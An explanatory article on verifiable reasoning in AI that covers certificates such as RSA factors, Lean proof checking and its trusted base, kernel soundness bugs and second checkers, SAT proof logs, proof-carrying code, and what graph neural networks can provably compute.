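# Verifiable reasoning in AI: graph-based methods and formal proof checking

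## What makes an answer checkable

Verifiable reasoning is the study of how to get AI systems to produce answers that people can check without trusting the system. Researchers use two main approaches, often together. Formal proof checking requires an argument written in a logical language with fixed rules, so that a small program can accept or reject every step. Graph-based methods represent an argument, or a store of facts, as a set of items with links between them. People use these graphs to guide the search for proofs, record what a conclusion depends on and look for mistakes in a model's reasoning. Both approaches are older than today's language models, but the models have increased the volume of arguments to check by producing them faster than anyone can read them.

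### Finding and checking

Checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it, as with factoring large numbers. A computer can easily multiply two large primes (numbers divisible only by one and themselves), but recovering the primes from their product is extremely difficult. Business Standard's *Explained* describes how RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on that difficulty. One such product is RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public list of challenge numbers. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gave its two 135-digit prime factors, which he had found on 19 September with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

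Anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them. A reader can start by hand with the last three digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A wrong pair might pass this small test by luck, but it would not pass the full multiplication, which a laptop finishes in well under a thousandth of a second.

Finding factors of this size takes far more computing than checking them. Factoring the 250-digit RSA-250 took roughly 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years of work for a single processor core, according to *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020). Eric Lu of the company Cognition obtained the factors of the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, after about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI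 agenti* (2026) reports his cost estimate of about $414,000. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the factors of RSA-896 followed 16 days later, from a search that ran on idle GPUs.

The check doesn't depend on how the factors were found. Lu had AI coding agents tune a well-known algorithm, while *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) reports factoring the smaller RSA-155 with a different algorithm in 700.6 GPU-hours. In each case, and even if the factors had been a lucky guess, anyone can check them by multiplying them together, without reading the search code or trusting whoever ran it. Evidence that comes with an answer and lets a simple program confirm it is called a *certificate*.

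A certificate supports only one exact claim, though. Multiplying the two numbers shows that they are factors of RSA-896, but showing that they are prime takes a separate test, which is also fast. A check can be fast even if the search is not hard. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, and in late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast method. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that the paper at the centre of the alarm did not concern RSA. If the rumours had been true, much encryption would have failed, but multiplication would still have been just as good a check.

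### One argument in four forms

Few questions have an answer that anyone can multiply out. For most claims the nearest thing to a certificate is a proof, an argument in steps small enough to check one at a time. Here is a very small one in English:

> Every cat is a mammal. Misty is a cat. Therefore Misty is a mammal.

A reader accepts this at once, partly from knowing what the words mean. A program needs a version that leaves nothing to the reader's good sense. In Lean, a language that many mathematicians now use for the purpose, the claim looks like this:

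```
example (Animal : Type) (Cat Mammal : Animal → Prop) (misty : Animal)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Cat x → Mammal x)
    (h2 : Cat misty) :
    Mammal misty
```

The first line introduces a collection of animals, two properties that an animal may have, and one particular animal. The lines labelled `h1` and `h2` are the premises. In `h1`, the symbol `∀ x` means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then". The conclusion comes after the last colon. Together, these lines form a *formal statement*, a claim written in a logical language with fixed rules, so that a program can decide whether a given proof establishes it. This one has no proof yet, and a formal statement may be false.

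The proof takes one more line:

```
    := h1 misty h2
```

Lean treats `h1` as a function that takes an animal and evidence that it is a cat, and returns evidence that it is a mammal. The proof applies this function to `misty` and `h2` to get the conclusion. A *formal proof* is a complete chain of such steps, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step.

Lean would reject this line if the argument were reversed, with "Misty is a mammal" as `h2` and "Misty is a cat" as the conclusion. People do make this mistake in longer arguments. The line would fail because `h1` can only be applied to evidence that Misty is a cat, which `h2` would no longer provide.

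One statement can have many proofs. Calculemus (2023), a Spanish collection of Lean exercises, gives eight proofs of one small fact about two numbers. Some spell out the steps, and the last is a single command that starts an automatic search. The same program checks all eight, so it makes no difference whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, tells his audience in the slides *Lean* that they need not trust him or his automation, only the kernel, which is Lean's proof checker.

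The check shows that the conclusion about Misty follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. `Cat` and `Mammal` are only labels in this file, so the proof would still pass if `Fish` replaced `Mammal` throughout. The check also doesn't show whether the Lean lines mean what the English sentences mean, or whether the result is worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct and of no interest.

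Lean is a *proof assistant*, software that checks formal statements and proofs that people or AI systems write in it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. N. G. de Bruijn began Automath, an early language for mathematics that a computer could check, in the Netherlands in the late 1960s. In the 1970s, Robin Milner's LCF introduced a design that many later systems follow, in which only a small core of code can declare something a theorem. The Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges, made the need for machine checking plain. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* reports that after four years of review, twelve referees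 would say only that they were "99% sure" of it. Hales therefore set out in January 2003 to have a machine check the proof, and finished in August 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that this took about 20 work-years and that the result was about 500,000 lines long.

A shared *library* saves later authors some of that work. Lean's library is *Mathlib*, a community collection that by Hales's count in October 2026 held nearly 300,000 proved theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Once somebody has proved a standard inequality there, everyone else can cite it. Taylor gives Mathlib as the main reason for choosing Lean. The size of the collection makes it difficult to choose the few facts likely to help with the next proof, a problem researchers call *premise selection*.

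*Autoformalisation* aims to automate the rest of the work by having a machine translate ordinary language into formal statements or proofs. Given the English sentences about Misty, it would write the Lean lines above. Hales considers it a practical reality as of 2026, with AI systems that read a paper and produce the formal proof. However, no kernel can detect some translation errors. If the machine turned "every cat is a mammal" into "some cat is a mammal", the result would still be a well-formed formal statement, and Lean has no English text to compare it with.

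The fourth form of the argument is a drawing:

```
Every cat is a mammal ───┐
                         ├──▶ Misty is a mammal
Misty is a cat ──────────┘
```

This structure is a *graph*, a set of *nodes* joined in pairs by *links*. Here each node is a claim, and each link runs from a premise to the conclusion that depends on it.

The drawing is useful for a long proof, though hardly worth the trouble for three claims. Some Lean projects start from a "blueprint", which the Simons Foundation describes as a map of every formalised statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. One blueprint covered the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers grow. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend took on single goals from it, and 57 early-career researchers worked through the remaining goals at a workshop in June 2025.

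A graph of this kind also shows which conclusions to doubt when a premise turns out to be false. If Misty is actually a dog, every conclusion that depends on "Misty is a cat" loses its support, though it may still be true, as "Misty is a mammal" is. But a link records only a claim that one statement depends on another. Someone could draw an arrow from "Misty is a mammal" to "Misty is a cat", and the graph would not show that the step is invalid. A proof checker or a careful reader has to check whether each step holds.

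In a *knowledge graph*, the nodes are things and the links are facts about them, such as "Misty, is a, cat" and "cat, is a kind of, mammal". A program can answer whether Misty is a mammal by following these two links and can print the path as evidence, but the answer is only as reliable as the facts in the graph.

A *graph neural network* (GNN) is a neural network that computes over nodes and links. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, and in every round the network updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. After one round on the drawing above, the numbers at "Misty is a mammal" reflect both premises. The network then uses the final numbers to compute a score, which is a guess learned from training, for instance about how likely a library theorem is to help with a given goal.

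### What people mean by "verification"

People use "verification" for activities that support very different conclusions, and much of the confusion about "verified AI" comes from treating these activities as the same.

The narrowest use of checking is to verify a single output. A program takes an answer and its certificate, then accepts or rejects the pair. Examples include the multiplication for RSA-896, Lean's run over the cat proof, and the check of a 17-million-line proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When the output is a formal proof and the checker accepts it, that formal statement is proved, but the model's next answer could still be wrong.

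A different kind of proof establishes a property of the model that produced the output, for every input in a stated range. Suppose a small network sorts animals into cats and dogs from a few measurements. Someone might prove that, for every animal in a given list, no change of less than a millimetre in any measurement can switch the network's verdict. This proves that the verdicts are stable, but the network could still give the same wrong verdict about Misty after every such change. Proving that the verdicts are correct would require a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program, answer or action must do, and nobody has one for recognising cats.

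"Verification" can also mean using another model to estimate whether an output is right, which doesn't produce a proof. This second model, called a *grader*, is trained to score answers. It might give the cat argument 0.98 and the reversed argument 0.10, or it might give both 0.98. It can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. Graders are useful because they can score work that has no formal statement, such as a legal memo or a treatment plan.

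Even a very good grader differs in kind from a proof checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* rightly distinguishes AI models, which are statistical, from a checker, which is strictly literal. If a kernel accepts a proof that breaks the rules of its logic, it has a bug that someone can find and fix. A grader with a 2% error rate can pass a false claim while performing as measured.

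### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence for and against these methods comes from theorems, controlled experiments and records of use. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. For example, it can show that a certain type of GNN must give the same output for certain pairs of different graphs however long it is trained, which no number of trials could establish. The theorem does not establish whether a particular system in use meets those assumptions.

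A controlled experiment runs the same system on the same problems with one component changed, for example with a GNN choosing the premises and then with a simpler method. The difference in results measures what the component adds for that system and those problems. A gain measured with a weak language model may shrink or vanish with a strong one, so researchers have to repeat the comparison to find out whether it still holds.

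Records of how mathematicians, programmers or companies have relied on a check can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, but they are much worse at showing what caused what. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Three were later retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. This may be evidence in Lean's favour, but three is a small number, and the papers with Lean code may just have been easier to formalise. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on the OpenAI papers.

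## What a proof checker guarantees, and on what assumptions

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of a formal statement, and the kernel applies the rules of Lean's logic correctly, then the statement follows from Lean's *axioms*, the few claims that its users accept without proof. If the logic and axioms are also consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, no correct proof of its negation exists. Neither condition depends on who or what wrote the proof.

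Consistency matters because a single contradiction would make every statement provable. In Lean, the statement `False` should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it in one step. People who look for faults in Lean therefore try to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, given its stated assumptions. Soundness is a slightly stronger requirement than consistency. On Lean Zulip (2023), the Lean community's chat forum, the logician Mario Carneiro explained that soundness depends on an interpretation of what the statements are about, while consistency is more self-contained. For many claims about whole numbers, consistency is enough. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and Lean could confirm this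 by checking all the smaller primes. A Lean proof of the conjecture would then contradict that calculation. So if Lean is consistent, it can prove the conjecture only if the conjecture is true.

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the checker's acceptance to establish the intended claim: the logic, the axioms, the checker, the hardware and the formal statement. Much of the design of a proof assistant is meant to keep this list short.

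### From source text to kernel

The proof about Misty in the previous section was `h1 misty h2`. An author could also write `h1 _ h2` and leave the animal blank. Since `h2` is evidence about Misty, the blank can only be `misty`, and a part of Lean called the *elaborator* fills it in. The elaborator also runs *tactics*, commands that build pieces of a proof automatically, and translates the result into a much smaller language that leaves nothing implicit. The kernel then checks the translated proof.

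The elaborator is large and changes often, but a mistake there can't make a false statement pass a correct kernel, because the kernel rejects any bad proof the elaborator produces. Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, describes such a case in its release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). The tactic `grind` could treat two forms of the same machine number as different values, and the kernel once rejected a proof built on that error. The elaborator also has its own type checker, and on Lean Zulip (2024) Carneiro described the kernel's checker as a backup in case the elaborator has a bug.

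Modus ponens, the rule that takes "if p then q" and "p" to "q", shows what the kernel does with a finished proof:

```
theorem modus_ponens (p q : Prop) (hpq : p → q) (hp : p) : q :=
  hpq hp
```

The proof is `hpq hp`, which applies `hpq` to `hp`. A reader can check it by hand from the types of its two parts. The type of `hpq` is `p → q`, so it is a function that takes evidence for `p` and returns evidence for `q`. Since `hp` is evidence for `p`, the whole expression is evidence for `q`. The statement of the theorem is `q`, so the proof passes.

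A long proof contains a huge number of steps like this one, but some comparisons take more work. The kernel has to calculate before it can compare `2 + 2` with `4`, which Lean treats as the same because one computes to the other. This relation is called *definitional equality*. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that the kernel also checks definitions of new types and generates a rule of induction for each. The trusted base includes the code for all of this, along with any special code a kernel adds to speed up calculations with whole numbers and text.

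Lean follows the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the creator of Automath. The criterion requires a system to produce complete proofs that a small separate program can check. The LCF design of the 1970s achieves a similar result without storing proofs. In LCF, a theorem is a protected kind of value that only a few trusted functions can create. For example, one function might take the theorems "if p then q" and "p" and return the theorem "q". Tactics can combine these functions in any order, but the programming language prevents them from creating a theorem any other way.

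An LCF system therefore saves the memory that full proofs would take up, but its users have to trust the language that protects the theorems. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out that people can print a stored proof, replay it, or damage it on purpose to test the checker. They can also check it again with a different program.

### Axioms, placeholders and shortcuts

Lean's standard library uses three axioms. *Propositional extensionality* makes two statements equal if each implies the other. *Choice* supplies a member of any collection known to be non-empty, without specifying which one. *Quotient soundness* makes items equal in a new collection if they are grouped as equivalent, so treating 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock as the same hour makes them equal in the new collection of hours. Ordinary mathematics uses all three freely, and together they imply that every statement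 is either true or false.

Nobody can prove outright that these axioms are consistent, but logicians have compared them with ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which underlie most modern mathematics. The comparisons involve *inaccessible cardinals*, sizes of infinity so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) cites his earlier proof that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when any finite number of these cardinals is added. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, uses a slightly stronger theory, ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, and shows that it proves exactly the same statements as Lean about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean would therefore mean that this stronger theory is inconsistent too.

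An author can add further axioms, including false ones. The most common addition is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles a file containing `sorry` with a warning and lets later proofs use the unproved statement, which is convenient when planning a long project. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, so it reveals a `sorry` even in a lemma that the theorem uses only indirectly.

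Other shortcuts enlarge the trusted base less visibly. The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, which is much faster than computing inside the kernel but requires trusting the compiler as well. Lean code can also add a declaration to the current session without having the kernel check it. On Lean Zulip (2023), Adam Topaz objected that users should never be able to add a proof of `False` this way. Eric Wieser replied that the feature lets Lean reload saved work without rechecking everything.

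Comparator, which Lean FRO's *About* dates to June 2026, deals with several of these tricks. It builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it to a file and checks that file separately. It also compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the intended statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) had already shown why this comparison is necessary. Its example redefines the plus sign as multiplication, after which Lean correctly accepts `1 + 0 = 0`.

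### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* reports that people have found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Carneiro wrote in 2024 that nobody had ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. At least one has been reported in the kernel of Lean 4.

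Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1*, released on 22 July 2026, fixed a bug that let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO pointed out that such a program already had cruder ways to cheat, and that checking with Comparator stopped this attack.

A more serious bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar, followed six days later. Some type definitions are so complicated that the kernel first builds a simpler helper definition and checks that. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains that the kernel never checked any part of the original definition that was missing from the helper, so that part could be nonsense. It remained when the definition was exported to a file, so Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug worked even against Comparator.

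A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had another, and Kumar built a proof that exploited both. This weakens the argument in Hindustan Times that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That argument works well for accidental mistakes, but an attacker can use a single file to exploit a different bug in each checker.

The August release listed twelve changes to the kernel. Lean FRO described five of them as fixes for soundness problems, including the two from July, and a sixth as a possible one. Two of the five problems affected people who relied on Comparator without a second checker.

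That release still accepted a proof of `False` that exploited the kernel's record of equalities it had already established. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes the method, which involves three expressions, A, B and C. The kernel's comparison found A equal to B and B equal to C, but did not find A equal to C. The kernel could still use its record to conclude that A equals C, but it consulted the record only if A and C had the same *hash*, a short number computed from an expression as a kind of fingerprint.

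The exploit's author chose expressions whose hashes matched at one stage of processing a definition and differed at the next. As a result, the kernel produced two inconsistent results about the definition and generated a broken rule of induction. One part of the rule expected four inputs but another supplied three, which allowed a proof of `False`. Checking the exported file with the same kernel did not reveal the error, because the kernel generated the same broken rule. The developers have since changed the record so that a hash can no longer affect the result.

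None of these faults is likely to make the kernel accept a lemma that contains an accidental mistake, since each exploit took careful construction. They are more worrying when an automated search produces the proofs and keeps whatever the kernel accepts, because the search might trigger a bug without anyone intending to cheat.

### Second checkers, and checkers with proofs

The main defence against kernel bugs is to check the exported proof again with a program that shares no code with the official kernel. Lean FRO (2026) explains that a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would have caught alone. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs such checkers on the same set of valid and invalid proofs. In a February update on Lean Zulip (2026), Joachim Breitner counted five checkers there. By late November the arena had 36 entries, but several are variants of the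 same program, so fewer than 36 are independent.

The November results for the official kernel and four others are below. The times are based on instruction counts, so they are comparable across machines.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs (97) | Valid proofs (150) | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| official | C++ | rejected 97 | accepted 150 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | rejected 97 | accepted 148, declined 2 | 16.0 min |
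| lean4lean | Lean | rejected 97 | accepted 143, rejected 7 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | rejected 94, declined 3 | accepted 144, declined 6 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | rejected 94, declined 3 | accepted 144, declined 6 | 9.6 min |

None of the five checkers accepted an invalid proof. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests include the bugs from the summer and the official kernel got its perfect score after those bugs were repaired. The 97 invalid proofs can show only that a checker rejects known kinds of error. Covering unknown kinds requires a proof about the checker itself.

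Carneiro's lean4lean was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. He wrote it in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it in Lean, and the proofs so far cover parts of the kernel. The work on Coq went further, producing a checker with a proof that it accepts everything the written rules allow and nothing else. The work omits a few features of the full system, including modules.

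The claim for con-leche and con-ron is stronger. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes them as coming with a formal argument that they cannot accept a false proof. Both were among the checkers that accepted the Riemann Hypothesis proof. Maier does not list the argument's assumptions, but a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 limits what they can be.

By Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem*, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it has clearly stated rules and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a checker accepted every valid Lean proof, and it could be proved in Lean that the checker never accepts `False`. It would then follow in Lean that `False` has no proof. Lean would have proved its own consistency, which is possible only if Lean is inconsistent.

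A soundness proof for a Lean checker must therefore either assume more than Lean does, for example a larger infinity, or cover only part of Lean's logic. The developers of the Coq checker instead proved that their program follows the written rules and, because of Gödel's theorem, assumed part of the argument for the rules themselves. A proof that Lean's program follows its rules would have ruled out the Lean bugs of summer 2026, which were mistakes in the program.

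The proof also has to describe the program that runs. Con-leche is written in Lean, so its users rely on Lean's compiler. Con-ron is written in Rust, so someone has to show that the Rust code matches what the proof describes. No proof about software covers a fault in the processor. The two checkers are also more limited in what they accept. Nanoda and the official kernel accepted the arena's test from Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, but con-leche and con-ron declined it.

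### Valid proofs that nobody finds or no kernel accepts

In principle, a computer can find a proof of any provable statement by listing all possible texts in order of length and running the checker on each. If a statement has no proof, the search never ends. No program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt.

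If a program halts, Lean can prove that it does by following the run step by step, and if Lean is sound, it cannot prove this of a program that runs forever. A method that could always determine whether a statement has a proof would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible. Finding proofs will thus always depend partly on guesswork, whether by people, tactics or language models.

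Even checking a given proof can run into undecidability in Lean. Carneiro showed that no program can correctly decide, for every pair of Lean expressions, whether they are definitionally equal. The difficulty comes from functions that call themselves, which Lean allows if a proof shows that the calls eventually stop. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so its rules can allow another call whatever the proof looks like. A false assumption may allow a "proof" that an endless process ends, and the calls can then go on forever. To decide equality in every case, the kernel would have to solve Turing's halting problem.

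Practical kernels therefore use a method that works in nearly all cases but sometimes misses an equality. As a result, a kernel can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The proof's author can usually get it accepted by mentioning B explicitly.

Until August 2026, a valid proof could also fail in Lean because the depth of calculation its kernel allowed depended on the available memory. The same proof could pass on one computer and fail on another. Lean FRO has since tied the limit to a setting that is the same everywhere. The arena ranks checkers first by the invalid proofs they accept and then by the valid ones they reject, because accepting an invalid proof destroys the guarantee, while rejecting a valid one only wastes some of its author's time.

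### Certificates without a proof assistant

Many useful certificates need a far simpler logic than Lean's. A *SAT solver* is a program that decides whether any assignment of values to true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and plan schedules. If an assignment meets all the conditions, it serves as the certificate, and anyone can test it against them. Otherwise, the solver has to show that every assignment fails.

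Take two variables, a and b, and four conditions. The method of *resolution* refutes them in three steps:

```
1.  a or b
2.  not a or b
3.  a or not b
4.  not a or not b
5.  b                  (from 1 and 2)
6.  not b              (from 3 and 4)
7.  contradiction      (from 5 and 6)
```

Resolution takes two conditions, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and joins what remains. In line 5, b must be true because condition 2 requires it if a is true and condition 1 requires it if a is false. By the same reasoning, conditions 3 and 4 require b to be false.

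A real solver may derive millions of new conditions before it reaches a contradiction. It writes them to a *proof log*, usually without recording how it derived each one, and a separate checker tests them in order. For the example above, the log could be just "b" and "contradiction". The checker tests the first entry by assuming that b is false. Condition 1 then makes a true, and condition 2 fails, so b must be true. Given b, condition 3 makes a true and condition 4 fails, which confirms the contradiction. The checker only follows forced consequences like these, so it can be much simpler than the solver. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic sends problems about machine numbers to a SAT solver and then checks the log.

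Logs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. It showed that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours gives all three numbers of some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the same colour. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that for some families of problems even the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with problem size, so a short certificate of this kind doesn't always exist. Like any certificate, a log covers only the exact claim it was made for, which here concerns the conditions that the solver received.

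George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) used certificates to decide whether a program from a stranger is safe to run. The receiver first publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only from the memory it has been given. The supplier sends the program with a proof. The receiver's computer then derives from the program a formula that, if true, means the program obeys the policy. If the program reads entry i of a list of ten, numbered from 0, the formula requires that i lies between 0 and 9 at that point. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula, and the program can then run at full speed with no further safety checks.

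The receiver has to trust the scanner and checker, the computer that runs them, the logic and the policy, but not the supplier or the compiler that produced the code. If the program is altered in transit, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer fits it. An altered program can pass only if the proof still shows that it obeys the policy, though it may no longer do what the receiver wanted.

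## What can be proved about graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) gives a score without a proof, so nobody can check its answers the way a kernel checks a formal proof. But the network is a short program made of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so researchers can prove theorems about it. Some of these theorems cover every GNN of a given design and show what no amount of training can achieve. Others cover a single trained network and hold for every input graph.

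### Two rounds of message passing

In each round of *message passing*, every node combines its own numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. For a node v, the usual formula is:

```
h_t(v) = α( A_t · h_{t-1}(v)  +  B_t · Σ h_{t-1}(u)  +  b_t )
```

Here h_t(v) is the list of numbers at v after round t, and the sum runs over all neighbours u of v. Training sets the weights A_t and B_t and the constants b_t, which are the same for every node. The *activation function* α is fixed and simple. A common choice is *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

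*Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2026) works through a graph of three nodes, each holding one number. Node A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. A node's neighbours are the nodes it links to. In the first round, each node replaces its number with −3 times that number plus 2 times the sum of its neighbours' numbers. In the second, each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own.

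| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbours' sum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 × own + 2 × sum | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| After ReLU (end of round 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbours' sum | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Own + sum, after ReLU (end of round 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

To get a yes-or-no answer for each node, the network compares the node's final number with a threshold. If the threshold is 1, the answer is yes for A and C and no for B. C's final 4 came from A, which had received it from B and C in the first round. Each round carries information one link further, so after L rounds a node's numbers depend only on nodes at most L links away.

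### Different graphs with the same output

The *Weisfeiler-Lehman test* compares two graphs by a similar process, with colours instead of numbers. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour only if they had the same colour before and had the same number of neighbours of each colour. The rounds stop when no colour splits further. If the two graphs then have different counts of nodes of some colour, they are different, but they may still be different if all the counts match.

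No GNN of the kind above can tell apart two nodes that this test can't. Schwarzentruber (2025), in an earlier edition of *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, states that if two nodes have the same colour after t rounds, every GNN gives them the same numbers after t rounds. This is because the new colour records everything that goes into the update formula. A GNN can lose some of this information by summing, since 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 are equal, but it can't add any.

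The standard example compares a ring of six nodes with two separate triangles:

```
1 ── 2 ── 3          1 ── 2      4 ── 5
│         │           \  /        \  /
6 ── 5 ── 4            3           6
```

Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours. If all the nodes start out blue, each has two blue neighbours, so the test never gives them different colours. Likewise, if every node starts at 1 and the weights are a, b and c, every node in both graphs moves to α(a + 2b + c), and the values stay equal in every later round. The sum over all six nodes is therefore the same for both graphs, so no choice of weights can separate them, even though one is connected and the other isn't.

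The same argument applies to any two graphs of equal size in which all nodes start alike and have the same number of neighbours. Schwarzentruber gives the example of the molecules decaprismane and dodecahedrane, whose graphs each have 20 nodes, with three neighbours per node.

Such failures occur only in graphs with a lot of symmetry. For two random graphs, the chance that the test fails shrinks to zero as the graphs grow, and the test always distinguishes two different trees (connected graphs without loops). Stronger tests, which have matching GNNs, colour pairs of nodes. They can separate the triangles from the ring in the example, because two linked nodes have a common neighbour only in the triangles, but they have to track 36 ordered pairs instead of six nodes. An ordinary GNN that ranks premises for a theorem prover must still give equal scores to two statements whose graphs the colour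 test can't separate.

### Which questions a GNN can answer

The colour test determines which nodes a GNN must treat alike, but not which questions it can answer. In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) addressed this for questions in *first-order logic*, the logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". They counted a question as answerable if a single GNN answers it correctly for every node of every graph.

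Standard GNNs can answer exactly the questions that can be expressed in *graded modal logic*. The simplest of these are about a node's colour. Others are built by combining questions with "and" and "not", or by asking whether at least N neighbours have some property, as in "Is this node red, with at least two blue neighbours?" That property can itself be defined by a question of this kind, about the neighbours' own neighbours.

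Barceló and colleagues showed that a GNN can answer all of these by giving each part of the question its own number, 1 for true and 0 for false. They used an activation function called *truncated ReLU*, written α, which changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. "At least two blue neighbours" then becomes α(number of blue neighbours − 1), which is 0 for none or one and 1 for two or more. "P and Q" becomes α(P + Q − 1), and "not P" becomes 1 − P. Each level of nested conditions on neighbours takes one more round.

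The other half of the theorem is that a GNN can't answer any other first-order question. One example is "Is this node red, and is there a green node anywhere in the graph?" In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, the last node is L + 1 links from the first, so turning the last node green doesn't change the output of a GNN with L rounds at the first node. The correct answer changes from no to yes, so the GNN is wrong in one of the two cases.

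One remedy is a *global readout*, which adds the sum over all nodes in the graph to the update formula in every round. Barceló and colleagues proved that GNNs with readout can answer every question in two-variable first-order logic with counting (C2). Formulas in this logic can use only two variables, x and y, but can reuse each for a new node. For example, a formula can express that x is red and some node not linked to x has at least two blue neighbours. Barceló and colleagues left open whether GNNs with readout can answer any other first-order questions. Hauke and Wałęga have since shown that they can, in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2*.

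In plain words, the results look like this:

| Question about a node | Standard GNN | With readout |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have at least three blue neighbours? | yes | yes |
| Does it have a neighbour with two red neighbours? | yes | yes |
| Is there a blue node anywhere in the graph? | no | yes |
| Is it part of a triangle? | no | no |
| Does any chain of links from it, however long, lead to a red node? | no | no |

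Readout doesn't help with triangles because the sum over all nodes is the same for the ring and the two triangles. The example for the last row is a graph containing two equally long chains, one of which has a red node at its end. If the chains are long enough, their middle nodes have identical surroundings, and the readout is the same for both because they are in the same graph.

This last question matters for graphs of arguments, where people want to know whether a conclusion depends, at any distance, on a premise later found to be false. A GNN with seven rounds and no readout can't use information from a premise eight links back. An ordinary program can answer the question exactly by following the links, so there is no reason to train a network for it.

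A "no" in the table means only that no network is right on every graph. Barceló and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training networks to pick out red nodes in graphs that contain a blue node. With readout, networks reached 100% accuracy in one round. Without it, seven rounds gave about 89% on chains, a weak result because labelling every node negative would have scored about 80%. On random graphs, where most nodes are a few links apart, seven rounds without readout gave about 96%. On a real dataset of interacting proteins, readout brought no improvement.

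GNNs can also answer some questions that can't be expressed in first-order logic, such as whether a node has more blue neighbours than red ones. A GNN can compute α(number of blue − number of red), which is 1 if there are more blue neighbours and 0 otherwise.

### Proving a property of one network

The theorems about logic describe what training could produce, but they don't show what a particular trained network computes. Someone who wants to rely on that network needs a proof about its weights.

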